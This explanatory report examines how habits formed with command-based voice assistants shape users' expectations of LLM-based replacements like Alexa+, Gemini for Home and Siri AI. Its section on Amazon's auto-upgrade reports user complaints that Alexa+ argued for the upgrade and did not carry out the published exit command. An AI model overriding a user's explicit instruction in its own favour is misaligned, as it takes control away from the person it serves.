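# How users' mental models from command-based voice assistants mislead them about generative AI

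## Command assistants, generative assistants and mental models

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests or acts on them, for example by setting a timer or switching off a lamp. Apple launched Siri in 2011, Amazon launched Alexa about three years later, and Google Assistant followed in 2016. By early 2025, Amazon counted 600 million Alexa-powered devices worldwide, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free for All Prime Members, Expands Access for Non-Members* (2025). For most of their history, all three products were command-based assistants, which match each request to one of a fixed set of actions that engineers wrote in advance.

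Since 2025 the three companies have been replacing the software behind their voice assistants with large language models (LLMs). An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and produces its output piece by piece from learned probabilities. A generative assistant is one that uses an LLM to produce its replies and choose its actions. Little has changed from the outside. Users often have the same speaker as before, and it still responds to "Alexa" or "Hey Google".

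People who have used command-based assistants for years believe they know what a voice assistant is like. The question is whether they use those beliefs to predict how generative assistants will behave (carry-over, for short), and whether this misleads them about what a generative assistant can do, how reliable it is, how it fails and how much it decides without asking. The idea is plausible, but few studies have tested it directly. Stating it precisely also requires some knowledge of how both kinds of system work, because an old expectation can mislead only where they differ.

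### One request, two systems

*Gemini for Home*, Google's launch statement for the generative assistant that replaces Google Assistant on speakers and smart displays, includes a request to turn off all the lights except those in the office. Google says there that users had long asked for exceptions of this kind and that the new assistant can "now" handle them. Google Assistant, which is command-based, presumably could not, or not dependably, even though a child could follow the instruction.

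Products differ in the details, but the request passes through roughly these steps:

1. A small detector on the speaker compares incoming sound with the pattern of the wake word, "Hey Google" or "Alexa". Only after a match does the device process what comes next as a request.
2. Speech recognition turns the audio into text: "turn off all the lights except the office".
3. Intent classification assigns the text to one entry in a list of things the assistant can do, such as setting a timer, playing music or switching off a device. "Turn off" and "lights" both point to the last of these.
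4. Slot filling picks out the details that the chosen intent needs. An intent resembles a paper form with blanks in it. The switch-off form might have one blank for the type of device and another for the room.
5. A handler, which is a piece of ordinary program code for that one intent, reads the completed form and sends the "off" signal to every device that fits.
6. The assistant speaks a scripted reply that depends on the handler's result, perhaps "OK" or a sentence about a device it could not find. If the classifier found no intent that fitted well enough at step 3, the script is a refusal instead.

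The request goes wrong at step 4 because the form has no blank for an exception. If the slot filler puts "office", the only room in the sentence, into the room blank, the handler turns off the office lights and leaves the rest of the house lit, which is the reverse of what the user wanted. If it catches "all" and drops the rest, the handler turns off every light, including those in the office. The assistant might also refuse the request. An engineer can fix this fault by adding a blank for exceptions, but the assistant will still fail on the next construction that nobody foresaw.

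*LLM-Powered Conversational Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the older commercial assistants as mostly limited to single exchanges, either a question and answer or a command and response. It also describes them as relying mainly on rule-based keyword recognition, which is a little too simple, because large commercial systems also used statistical models to recognise speech and classify intents. These systems were still command-based because step 3 always produced one entry from a finite list, whatever the scores. Everything after that step was fixed code, so the same completed form led to the same action every time.

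The narrowness of command-based assistants also shaped how they went wrong. Mahmood and colleagues repeat a standard list of four speech errors: the assistant detects no speech, detects speech but does not recognise it, recognises it but has no way to handle it, or recognises it incorrectly. All four are failures to process the user's request. The list does not cover false answers, and there was little reason to include them for a system that recited scripts.

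A generative assistant can keep the first two steps unchanged. For an exploratory study with 20 participants, Mahmood and colleagues built a simple one by connecting ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to an Amazon Echo speaker. Alexa transcribed what the person said. The researchers' software added the conversation so far and a short instruction that the model was an AI assistant, then sent the whole text to ChatGPT. The speaker read out the reply. Once a set phrase had opened the session, the system answered without matching the user's words to a list of intents. The researchers found that the model handled most of the intent recognition failures that would have derailed an ordinary voice assistant, and that it sometimes began the repair itself when a request had not come through properly. However, their prototype could only talk and could not control devices such as lamps.

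An LLM is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers train the function by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. They then train it further on examples of helpful answers. To produce a reply, a program runs the function on the text so far, selects a token according to the probabilities and adds it to the end. The program repeats these steps until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

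Suppose the text so far ends with "I've turned off all the lights except the". The model might give "office" a probability of 96 per cent and "ones" 2 per cent, and spread the rest over many thousands of other pieces of text (the figures are invented). The program may pick the most likely piece every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Random draws are one reason the same request can produce differently worded replies. The program never selects the reply from a stock of approved sentences.

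This procedure produces only text, so the model needs other software to switch off a lamp. Alongside the user's words, developers give the model a list of functions it may call, with each function's name, what it does and which details it needs. They also train the model to write function requests in a fixed format when appropriate. When the surrounding program detects a request, it runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

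In the office lights example, the model might first write a request for a list of the lights in the house. The program returns six lights with their rooms. The model then writes a request to switch off the five that are not in the office. The program sends the signals and reports that all five are off, and the model writes a closing sentence for the speaker to read aloud. The model handles the exception by drawing on patterns it learned from the many sentences containing "all except" in its training text, so nobody had to write code for exceptions.

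The launch announcements only outline how this works. Amazon uses the term "experts", which Retail TouchPoints explains as groups of systems, instructions and APIs (the fixed requests through which one program uses another), with each group handling a particular kind of task. Apple (2026) mentions a "system orchestrator" that its new assistant uses to reach a search index and an "App Toolbox" on the user's device. The real systems surely differ in detail from the sketch above. For instance, an assistant might have the list of lights in its input from the start and need only one call.

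In a generative assistant, the function that turns off the lamp is still ordinary code, as fixed as the old handler and quite possibly the same code. The LLM now selects the function, supplies its details, sets the number and order of the calls, and writes the reply. The last change is the least visible to the user. The command pipeline produced its "OK" from the handler's result, whereas the closing sentence in the generative pipeline is more predicted text. That sentence will normally agree with what happened, because the report from the lamps is part of the LLM's input, but no rule forces it to agree unless the developers add a separate check.

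### Mental models

Users understand a voice assistant through a mental model rather than through diagrams like these. A mental model is a working idea of what a system does and how, which people use to predict its behavior and decide how to act. The term comes from cognitive psychology. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal, say that people build such a model through interaction, and that prior knowledge and expectations shape it. On that account, we would expect people new to a smart speaker to carry over their model of the last one they used.

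*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), a study of people personalising a music recommender, distinguishes functional from structural mental models. Someone with a functional model knows how to use the system without knowing how it works in any detail, while someone with a structural model also understands how and why it works as it does.

A long-standing user of Google Assistant might know that the wake word comes first, that naming the device and the room gets results, and that commands with exceptions fail. To keep only the office lights on, this user says "turn off all the lights", waits, and then says "turn on the office lights". This is a good functional model, and it requires no notion of intents or slots. A user with a structural model has some idea that the assistant is filling in a form, and so can explain why the exception fails and predict that "everything but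 the office" will fail too.

When an LLM replaces the old assistant, the functional model still works. Short commands still turn lights off, and so does the two-step workaround for the exception. The user gets the expected result each evening, so has no occasion to find out that the workaround is now unnecessary. The structural model, if it was right about the old assistant, is now wrong in places, and some of those places matter. For example, a user who takes "OK" to mean the code ran is reasoning correctly about a pipeline that no longer exists. Probably few people ever held so definite a theory, but habit is enough to carry old expectations over to the new assistant.

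Carry-over is hard to measure. Sanchez and colleagues complain that researchers study mental models with methods that are hard to compare, including interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests and free drawing, and that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is. They add that researchers often use the term interchangeably with related ones such as "folk theories". The choice of method could determine whether a study finds carry-over. People asked to explain how Alexa works may have almost nothing to say, even though the way they phrase requests still shows ten years of practice, so a study based on interviews could miss a strong effect. A study that only counted short commands could find an effect where there is none, because a short command may simply be the quickest way to turn off a lamp.

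Sanchez and colleagues also give a hypothetical but realistic example of a harmful misconception. Programmers keep a file called .gitignore, which lists the files that Git, a widely used program for tracking changes to code, should ignore. A programmer may believe that a coding agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal, using other software) cannot read the listed files, and so let it send sensitive data to an outside company. The workshop proposal does not present this as carry-over, but it is similar, because the programmer takes a belief that is roughly correct about Git and applies it to a newer tool that works alongside it.

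### The switch, 2025 to 2026

Amazon moved first, announcing Alexa+ in February 2025. The assistant has an "entirely new architecture" that runs on LLMs from Amazon's own Nova family and from the AI company Anthropic. Early access began in the United States over the following weeks, with priority for owners of certain Echo Show devices, the Amazon speakers with screens. Retail TouchPoints reported in an update that by 6 February 2026 Alexa+ was free for every member of Prime, Amazon's paid subscription programme, and cost others $19.99 a month. It was still free to members in October, when *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) listed Echo speakers, tablets, the app and the web as ways to reach it.

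Some of those members had not chosen Alexa+. In January 2026 Amazon began moving Prime accounts to it without asking first, according to *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (Ticong, 2026). After the change, Amazon showed a notification telling users they could undo it by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+." Many of the users Ticong found complaining on Reddit said they noticed only when the voice or behaviour seemed different. Others reported slower responses and trouble with simple music requests, though some thought the new assistant was more capable. People who post complaints are a poor sample of Prime members, and Ticong gives no count. Still, the reports establish that some households never decided to adopt a new product, so they had no obvious occasion to revise what they expected of the assistant.

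A few users complained that when they spoke the exit phrase, the assistant explained or defended the benefits of the upgrade and did not switch back. If their reports are accurate, the assistant was responding conversationally to a phrase that Amazon had published as a command. A fixed handler would have carried out the command or given a scripted error.

Google announced Gemini for Home nearly a decade after it brought Google Assistant into people's homes. In its launch statement, Google promised the new assistant for every speaker and smart display it had made in the last decade, at first through an early-access programme that users had to join. The wake phrase stayed "Hey Google". Google was unusually frank in telling customers that for years they had to use "rigid, specific commands". The basic assistant comes with the device, but the most free-flowing form of conversation, in which users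 don't need to repeat the wake phrase, requires a subscription from $10 a month.

Apple was the last to switch, and its switch is the least complete. On 8 June 2026 it announced Siri AI, a version of Siri "rebuilt from the ground up" that still responds to "Hey Siri". Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training it. Apple said in June that Siri AI would launch as a beta, in English only, and released it to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September. On 26 October it added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026).

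Large groups of Apple's customers still cannot use Siri AI. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and Apple announced no release date for China. In the European Union it runs on Macs but did not come to iPhones or iPads with iOS 27. Apple blames this on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026).

Apple's speakers are further behind than its phones. The original HomePod mini will not get Siri AI and keeps "classic Siri", according to Hardy (2026), in *Original HomePod mini won't get Siri AI*. Siri AI was still to come to its successor, the HomePod mini 2, in mid-November, when Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases tvOS 27.2.1 With Siri AI Alongside HomePod 27.2.1*, reported its arrival on older Apple TV boxes. By 30 November, developers could use it on the HomePod mini 2 in test software if they had a suitable iPhone or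 iPad paired to the speaker, according to AppleInsider's *HomePod mini 2 gets Siri AI, iPhone Duo face unlocks explained* (2026). Two days later, Morgan (2026), in *Apple’s HomePod mini 2 now has Siri AI*, wrote that owners could use it after a software upgrade, probably to the same test version.

In December 2026, someone with a recent iPhone and an original HomePod mini can say "Hey Siri" in the hall and reach an LLM, then say it in the kitchen and reach the command-based assistant. A user in Paris can have the new Siri on a Mac and the old one on their phone. For these users, the old mental model is still correct about half the time, but they can't tell from the name which assistant they are using.

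## What years of command assistants taught their users

Most people started with high hopes for voice assistants and gradually lost them through using the products. *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) documented this early, when Siri was about three years old and the first Amazon Echo was just coming onto the market. Between November 2014 and February 2015, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 people, nearly all British, who considered themselves regular users of an assistant. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now (the forerunner of Google Assistant) and one used Microsoft's Cortana; two people used both Siri and Google Now. They were asked about their technical knowledge, the simplest and most complex things they asked for, and how they went about at least one request, step by step.

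### From jokes to timers

All but one of the 14 users began by playing with the assistant. They asked for jokes and hunted for "Easter eggs", the funny replies that engineers had attached to particular phrases. This was a friendly introduction, but it could mislead, because an assistant that answers a silly question wittily seems able to understand a sensible one. Denise, who used Siri, was surprised that it "nailed the jokes" but had trouble with her other requests, and wondered whether she had spoken clearly enough. Luger and Sellen think the humour and conversational manner led users to expect more intelligence than the systems had. This effect was strongest among people with little technical knowledge, who also began with the highest hopes. Google Now had less personality, and its users treated it as voice search and had more realistic expectations.

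Marketing probably played a part too. Long and Chilton (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers*, point to the words "smart" and "intelligent assistant" in the branding, although they say they can't tell whether people got their ideas from the branding or from the assistant's human-sounding voice.

Most people made up their minds about Siri after it had failed somewhere between two and six times at a task that mattered. Allan tried several times to book cinema tickets and then stopped asking. Sarah tried Siri while driving and while looking after her children, but she kept having to stop and type, and she more or less gave up on it. People kept using Siri for the weather, reminders, alarms, directions and similar tasks. Some people noticed better speech recognition after a software update, but they often weren't sure whether they had imagined it.

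All 14 also changed how they spoke. Someone might begin with "should I take an umbrella today" and then strip the question down until it worked. They dropped words, slowed down, enunciated and changed their accents. Viv discovered that "weather" was enough on its own and concluded that Siri searched for keywords and ignored the rest, which is a crude but workable theory of intent classification.

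Smart speakers then brought the same kind of software into the home, and many owners formed the same habits. Long and Chilton interviewed 15 Alexa users between October 2021 and February 2022. Those who gave details had owned the device for about four years on average. Six of the 15 preferred to keep to simple tasks, and one described using the same five or six functions. Longer requests were risky because a misunderstanding halfway through meant starting again.

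*Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (Desai, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reviews three earlier studies of usage logs, one of which followed 88 households for an average of 110 days. Music, searches, timers or alarms, and the control of household devices recur across the studies. Apart from the searches and some small talk, most interactions consisted of a single command and an immediate response.

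Some people kept using their voice assistants for a variety of tasks. In late 2020, Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten residents of an American assisted living community who had used Alexa for at least a year, for *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults*. All ten still used it daily, some of them for trivia games or crossword spellings as well as music and alarms. A start-up called Soundmind had introduced them to the device, and every week staff handed out a one-page flyer of things to say to it. One man said he knew only what was on the flyer. These residents had a longer list of things to say than Sarah did, but they still relied on a list that someone had given them.

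### What people pictured inside

Years of use taught people very little about how the software worked. *Alexa, What's Inside of You* (2023) describes a citizen science workshop where 26 people drew how they imagined a voice assistant works. Every drawing showed the user speaking, something happening, and the assistant replying. Thirteen people added some idea of how the device takes in speech, such as by recording it. Only six showed anything about what happens to the request next, such as a database query, and five showed how the device produces its answer. People may know things they can't draw, but most of these 26 seem to have had a functional model of the assistant and almost no structural one.

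Interviews give the same impression. When Upadhyay and colleagues asked the residents where Alexa's responses came from, some did not know, and others named the internet, a computer or programming by "IT". One reason, according to Seymour and Such (2023) in *Ignorance is Bliss?*, is that a conversation does not show people which settings exist or that they can change them, as a menu does.

People understand voice assistants through comparisons rather than a theory. Desai and Twidale (2022) list four in the full title of *Is Alexa like a computer?* (a computer, a search engine, a friend, a silly child) and answer yes to all of them. Their interviews with 14 users of the Echo Dot, Amazon's small speaker, and their review of 80 research papers yielded 93 comparisons in total. In *Metaphors in Voice User Interfaces* (2023), they call these comparisons "contextually fluid". Someone looking up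 a fact tends to think of a search engine or a librarian, but may think of a companion when chatting with the same device a few minutes later. When something goes wrong, people compare the device to a silly child.

In *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) asked how older adults classify smart speakers. According to Desai and colleagues, the participants' answers also shifted between person and thing, depending on the task and setting.

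An assistant's manner of speaking alone can change what users compare it to. In *Like My Aunt Dorothy* (Chin, Desai and colleagues, 2023), 58 people aged 50 to 80 used a simulated assistant controlled by a hidden researcher. Some heard a formal version and others an informal one, with the same voice and content. Participants over 65 compared the formal version to librarians and teachers, and the informal one to spouses and relatives.

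Desai and colleagues later surveyed 130 Americans who used voice assistants at least weekly to find out which comparison suits which situation. Participants rated how formal and how dominant 20 characters were, on scales from 1 to 7, and then how formal and dominant they would want an assistant to be in various situations. For commands, they wanted a formality of 3.88 and a dominance of 3.06, almost the same as the genie's scores of 3.76 and 3.07. However, the survey measured the manner people prefer, and a match on these two traits does not mean that anyone thinks of Alexa as a genie.

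All this suggests that users relied on a handful of working rules, learned by trial and error, and explained the assistant's behaviour by picturing it as different characters at different times. It is therefore risky to speak of "the" old mental model, as if each user had one and applied it every time.

### Five expectations

None of these researchers set out to list what users had learned. Read together, their findings suggest five expectations of a command-based assistant:

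1. It does a short list of things.
2. The right words give the same result.
3. When it fails, you can tell.
4. It does only what was named.
5. Each request stands alone.

There is strong evidence of what people did with command assistants, but much weaker evidence of what they believed about them. Five of Long and Chilton's 15 interviewees thought they were not using Alexa to its full capacity. One wanted to "become a better user" and reach its real abilities, and some blamed themselves for failing to find them. Half of Luger and Sellen's interviewees said they did not know what their assistant could do. Some of them assumed it could do very little, while others felt lost among the possibilities. Two people whose usage logs show nothing but timers may therefore hold opposite views of the device, one thinking that timers are all it can manage and the other that it can do far more than she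 has learned to use.

Nearly every study shows people learning the second expectation, that there are right words to use. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) gives the most detailed record. It followed one Italian woman with Down syndrome as she used Alexa at home for nine months, including the summer of 2025. She used the older kind of assistant, which Senette contrasts with Alexa+. In the early months she repeated about 20 per cent of her commands after a failure. By the end she repeated fewer than 10 per cent, and her requests succeeded more often. Fewer retries could have meant that she was giving up sooner, but the rise in successes makes learning the better explanation.

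She partly had to learn which words the assistant recognised. She could stop the music with several everyday Italian expressions, but to hear her notifications she needed the word for "notification", which she did not normally use, and those requests kept failing. Two-word phrases failed about half the time, and across all her commands length made almost no difference to success. One person's results can't be generalised to all users, especially when her speech differs from what the recogniser was built for. They do suggest that using certain words matters more than keeping commands short, though many users seem to believe that short commands work best.

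There is less evidence for the other half of the expectation, that those words will give the same result next time. Luger and Sellen's interviewees came to trust the assistant with ordinary alarms after enough successes, which implies that they expected it to keep working. But many users knew that a command could fail once and work a moment later. Rob, who used Google Now while driving, repeated himself until it understood him. One of the residents in Upadhyay and colleagues' study waited a little before asking again. Another was delighted to notice that Alexa gave him a different answer about the weather on his tablet than on his Echo. Most of Luger and Sellen's interviewees could not say whether their assistant was learning from them, and the woman in Senette's study worried that relatives who used "my Alexa" would change its behaviour. Users probably expected, roughly, that the right words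 would give the same result if the device heard them properly.

The third expectation is that errors will be announced, meaning that users can notice them at once because the system says it has failed or plainly does the wrong thing. Users of command-based assistants often describe such errors. One of the residents was used to hearing that Alexa was not quite sure how to help. An Alexa user asked for the news headlines and got a podcast. Luger and Sellen's interviewees all counted it as a failure when the assistant fell back on a web search. They did not always understand the failures they noticed, though, and the less technical among them often concluded that the mistake was their own.

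This evidence comes from interviews, so it covers only the failures people noticed. Voice assistants also made silent errors, which look or sound like success. Desai and colleagues drew the examples for their survey from a collection of 199 real voice assistant failures, and the types they selected include incorrect information and partly correct answers. A speaker gives the wrong height for the Statue of Liberty in the same voice as the right one. Users can reasonably expect to notice a failure with lamps and music, because they can see or hear the result. That expectation was never safe for facts, even on the old systems, and users didn't apply it to messages, which they insisted on reading before sending.

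There is little evidence for the fourth expectation. None of these researchers asked people whether an assistant might do more than they had told it to, and the possibility may not have occurred to many users. Allan came closest when he complained that Siri could do one thing at a time and was bad at sub-tasks. The mistakes people feared also fit the expectation, because they involved one wrong action, typically a call to the wrong person. Nobody described an assistant that then took further steps of its own.

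Yet command-based assistants sometimes did things that nobody had asked for at that moment. In the assisted living community, when an exercise instructor requested a song, Alexa would play it and then keep playing others until she told it to cancel. One resident turned off her device's announcements of the day's activities because, by her account, they came every 15 minutes. Some of Long and Chilton's interviewees complained of unwanted hints and follow-up questions. These extras were all small and audible, so users could notice and stop them. It is fairer to say that people learned to expect nothing important beyond what they had requested, and even that is mostly inferred from how the products worked.

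There is better evidence for the last expectation. When Allan asked Siri about today's weather and then "what about tomorrow", it offered to search the web for those words. A resident in Upadhyay and colleagues' study called his exchanges with Alexa a "one-way conversation" because he could not follow up on an answer. The woman in Senette's study would ask Alexa what was on television that evening and then why a certain programme was not listed, and Alexa would reply that it did not understand.

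Oddly, people learned this lesson without accepting it. Most of Luger and Sellen's interviewees still thought an assistant should remember what they had just been talking about. In Senette's study, the follow-up questions appeared months in, as the woman grew more confident and began to treat Alexa as a partner in conversation. If that is typical, the fifth expectation should be among the easiest to correct, because users keep trying follow-up questions and a single one that works is enough to disprove it.

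### The habit of distrust

Speech recognition failed so often that many users also learned not to rely on their assistants, a lesson that cuts across all five expectations. Desai and colleagues cite an error rate of 33 per cent from a 16-week study of 12 older adults. Eleven of Long and Chilton's 15 interviewees described frustration with even simple tasks. Four of the five women Luger and Sellen interviewed found that their assistant could not reliably recognise their voice.

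Distrust kept some people from using help they would have liked. Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater (2020), in *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use*, put Echo Dots in the homes of seven older adults for three weeks. The participants, who had never used a voice assistant, liked the idea of timers and reminders but used them much less than the researchers expected. They doubted that these features were dependable, partly because a power cut or a lost internet connection would silence the device.

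Using command assistants also made some people careful. Many of Luger and Sellen's interviewees would not let the assistant place a call, for fear it would ring someone they had not spoken to in years and they would have to make conversation. All 14 looked at the screen to confirm anything complex. Even the two keenest users would not send a message without reading it first. One interviewee, Adam, was happy for Siri to read a text aloud while his phone was in his pocket, but he did not trust it to send the reply. These are good habits of oversight, meaning a user's ability to notice, question and stop or correct what a system does. They give people who keep them when using a generative assistant some protection against its mistakes.

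This protection is incomplete, though, because users had mostly learned to doubt whether the assistant would recognize their speech, and far fewer doubted its answers. Some participants in the three-week trial did worry about whether its health information was credible, according to Upadhyay and colleagues. But in the assisted living community, people used Alexa to check facts, and one man compared it to an encyclopedia. For users like him, better speech recognition would remove the main reason for caution without changing their trust in its answers.

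Users' distrust also faded on tasks the assistant did well. After enough ordinary alarms had worked, Luger and Sellen's interviewees stopped checking the screen and relied on the spoken confirmation, except for important alarms.

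## How old expectations reach a new system

People apply what they know from older systems to new ones, and this usually helps. Anyone who can drive one car can drive most others. Psychologists have described two ways this goes wrong, negative transfer and functional fixedness, and each would lead the owner of a newly upgraded speaker to make a different kind of mistake.

### Two ways for experience to mislead

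Negative transfer occurs when earlier learning interferes with a new task. A British driver in a hired French car, for example, reaches for the gear lever and hits the door. Someone who had never driven might stall the car but would not make that mistake. To demonstrate negative transfer, a study therefore has to show that people with the old experience perform worse on the new task than people without it, not just that they perform badly.

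Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, explains why people often fail to notice that their knowledge no longer applies. Surface similarities, such as shared vocabulary, do much to make people recall old knowledge, but that knowledge is useful only if the underlying workings also match. When only the surface matches, experienced people confidently apply what they know, while beginners proceed carefully. The problem is worse when mistakes are discovered late, because people have no chance to adjust.

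Mars writes about professionals such as doctors and forecasters, and offers theory rather than new data. Still, a speaker is a strong example of this kind of trap if it keeps its name, wake word and place on the kitchen shelf while the software that chooses its actions changes completely.

Functional fixedness is the tendency to see only the usual use of a thing. The classic demonstration is the psychologist Karl Duncker's candle problem. He gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that it would burn properly. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Many people never think of this, because they see the box only as a container. They do much better if the box is empty when they first see it.

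*Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025) reviews the research that followed Duncker's experiment. Other psychologists repeated the experiment, found the same tendency among people who had grown up with few manufactured tools, and even saw it in chimpanzees. The tendency seems to be a general feature of how minds handle familiar objects.

Functional fixedness leads people to overlook something useful, as in the candle problem, while negative transfer leads them to do something wrong, as with the driver in France. With a generative assistant, functional fixedness would produce underuse, as when an owner never asks the speaker to plan a week's meals because they have always used it as a timer. An owner who hears "OK" and wrongly concludes that the lamps are off would be showing negative transfer instead, as would one who assumes that the assistant will do only what was named.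 Both mistakes count as carry-over, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### A test with 450 crowd workers

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of carry-over from command-based assistants to an LLM. They recruited 540 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and kept data from 450 after removing those who rushed or failed attention checks. They particularly encouraged people with little or no experience of ChatGPT to take part.

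Participants first reported how often they used AI chatbots, search engines and "traditional" virtual assistants such as Alexa and Cortana, choosing from four answers ranging from never to daily. They then considered 18 things a person might want from ChatGPT, such as finding a familiar website, getting step-by-step instructions, checking a fact or weighing up a decision. For each one, they said whether ChatGPT could always do it, could do it fully or partly with the right prompt (the text a user writes to the model), or was unlikely to do it at all.

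Participants then spent up to 20 minutes using ChatGPT for one of six tasks. Three tasks were questions about whether employers should use AI in hiring, whether cities should use surveillance cameras, and whether everyone could live a carbon-neutral life. The other three were to rank diets, home insulation materials or apps for managing asthma. Everyone had to send at least four prompts, and after each response they had to say whether it had exceeded, met or fallen short of their expectations before sending another.

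The more often people used virtual assistants, the less they expected of ChatGPT for four of the 18 purposes, including tutorials and help with evaluating their own decisions. Frequent search engine users expected less of it for two kinds of summarising. Frequent chatbot users expected more of it for social and ethical questions and for open-ended searches for useful items. The result for virtual assistants looks very like functional fixedness. Assistants such as Alexa were never much use for talking through a decision, and their most frequent users expected the least help with that from ChatGPT.

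Liu and colleagues also describe the prompts of frequent assistant users as more directive and command-like. These users wrote the fewest hedges (words like "perhaps") and conversational fillers. The researchers used GPT-4 to sort all the prompts by type and found that frequent assistant users wrote more prompts asking for something specific as the conversation went on. People who used assistants less were more likely to refer back to the conversation or ask for something creative.

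### How much the numbers can bear

These effects are very small. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, and the four correlations between assistant use and expectations lie between −0.101 and −0.121. Squaring them gives the share of the variance in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is 1 to 1.5 per cent. If two participants picked at random differ both in how much they use assistants and in what they expect of ChatGPT as a source of tutorials, the heavier assistant user will have the lower expectation roughly 57 or 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Four-step answers are a crude measure, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger, but probably not by much.

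Some of the correlations may also be accidents. Eighteen purposes and three kinds of system make 54 correlations, and two or three of those would normally pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. Liu and colleagues report eight and write that all eight survived a standard correction for running many tests, which is hard to reconcile with the published figures. With 450 people, a correlation as strong as the strongest of the eight would turn up by chance about once in a hundred tests. A correction across all 54, or even just the 18 that concern assistants, would require a result much less likely to occur by chance. Perhaps the researchers corrected within smaller groups of tests. Eight is still more than chance would usually produce, and the four for assistants are all in the same direction. But those four come from the same people, and someone who thinks poorly of ChatGPT for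 one purpose is likely to think poorly of it for others, so they aren't four separate confirmations.

Liu and colleagues did not assign participants to use Alexa, so daily users may differ from the rest in age, work or patience, and any of these could affect what they expect of ChatGPT. The researchers also analysed each kind of experience separately, so their results can't show what assistant use adds after accounting for chatbot use. Their sample was young, with six in ten participants between 25 and 34 and fewer than one in a hundred aged 65 or over, so it barely covers the older Alexa users whom other researchers have studied.

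A low expectation might also be correct. After the chat, participants rated how far ChatGPT had fulfilled each purpose. Comparing these ratings with their earlier expectations would have been a good way to check who had underestimated it, but the published results don't include that comparison. They also don't include a comparison of how well heavy and light assistant users did the tasks, so the study provides no evidence about negative transfer in the strict sense, which requires experienced people to do worse.

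Some figures in the text differ from those in the tables. In the text, 41 per cent of participants rarely used virtual assistants and 27 per cent used them frequently, but the table gives 34 and 22 per cent. The share using a search engine at least weekly is 85 per cent in the text and 58 per cent in the table. The table's figure is difficult to believe, because it would mean that about four in ten of these people, who earn money on the web, used a search engine less than once a week.

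The account of how people wrote their prompts has the same problem. The table below compares participants who used each kind of system rarely (less than once a week, or never) with those who used it daily or almost daily. The figures are medians from Liu and colleagues, and an asterisk marks a significant difference across the usage groups, including weekly users.

| | Chatbots: rarely → daily | Search engines: rarely → daily | Virtual assistants: rarely → daily |
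|---|---|---|---|
| Length of prompt (characters) | 59 → 45* | 23 → 60* | 53 → 49 |
| Time spent writing it (seconds) | 12.0 → 9.6 | 6.9 → 13.8* | 13.8 → 10.3* |
| Similarity between prompts | 0.16 → 0.11* | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.14 → 0.12 |
| Number of prompts | 5 → 4* | 4 → 4 | 5 → 4* |

Liu and colleagues write that frequent assistant users made their prompts more alike, as if repeating a command in slightly different words. But their table shows slightly less similarity for these users, and the difference is not significant. The breakdown by task gives the claim some support, because similarity did rise with assistant use on the question about AI in hiring. But on that task, frequent users' prompts were also longer and used a wider range of words, unlike the commands people give Alexa.

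Liu and colleagues attribute those longer prompts to a rigid, command-driven habit, but elsewhere they treat frequent ChatGPT users' preference for concise prompts as a sign of constraint. If both long and short prompts can be evidence of fixedness, it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against it. The missing hedges and fillers are better evidence of a command style, though people also leave out "perhaps" when they know what they want.

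One result does fit the idea that assistant users had low expectations of ChatGPT. They rated its responses slightly higher than people who rarely used assistants did, and because the ratings were relative to expectations, low expectations would lead to higher ratings. But frequent chatbot users also gave higher ratings even though they had expected more of ChatGPT, which weakens this explanation.

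The remaining evidence weakly suggests that heavy users of command-based assistants expect less of an LLM on a few tasks that their old assistants did badly. The experiment's design may also have made carry-over hard to detect. Participants typed into an unfamiliar chat interface with a name unrelated to Alexa. If surface similarity brings old knowledge to mind, the effect should be larger for someone whose Echo switched to Alexa+. A better test would give half of a group of long-standing Alexa users a generative assistant with the familiar name and voice, and the other half the same software under a new name. Nobody seems to have run that experiment or repeated the one by Liu and colleagues.

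### The search engine as a rival

The main objection to the idea that expectations carry over from voice assistants is that people have other experience to draw on, and much of it looks more relevant than Alexa. ChatGPT, for example, has a text box, which most people associate with search engines.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users and asked how they thought it produced its answers. Eight described what the researchers call a "super searcher", which breaks a question into keywords, looks them up on the internet or in a database and combines the results. Four had almost no idea how it worked, and one of them called it a kind of magic. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a model that generates words one after another.

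The idea of ChatGPT as a "super searcher" was mostly wrong at the time, because ChatGPT usually answered without looking anything up. The idea is less wrong now that many generative assistants search the web before they reply, but an LLM still writes the answer and can depart from the search results.

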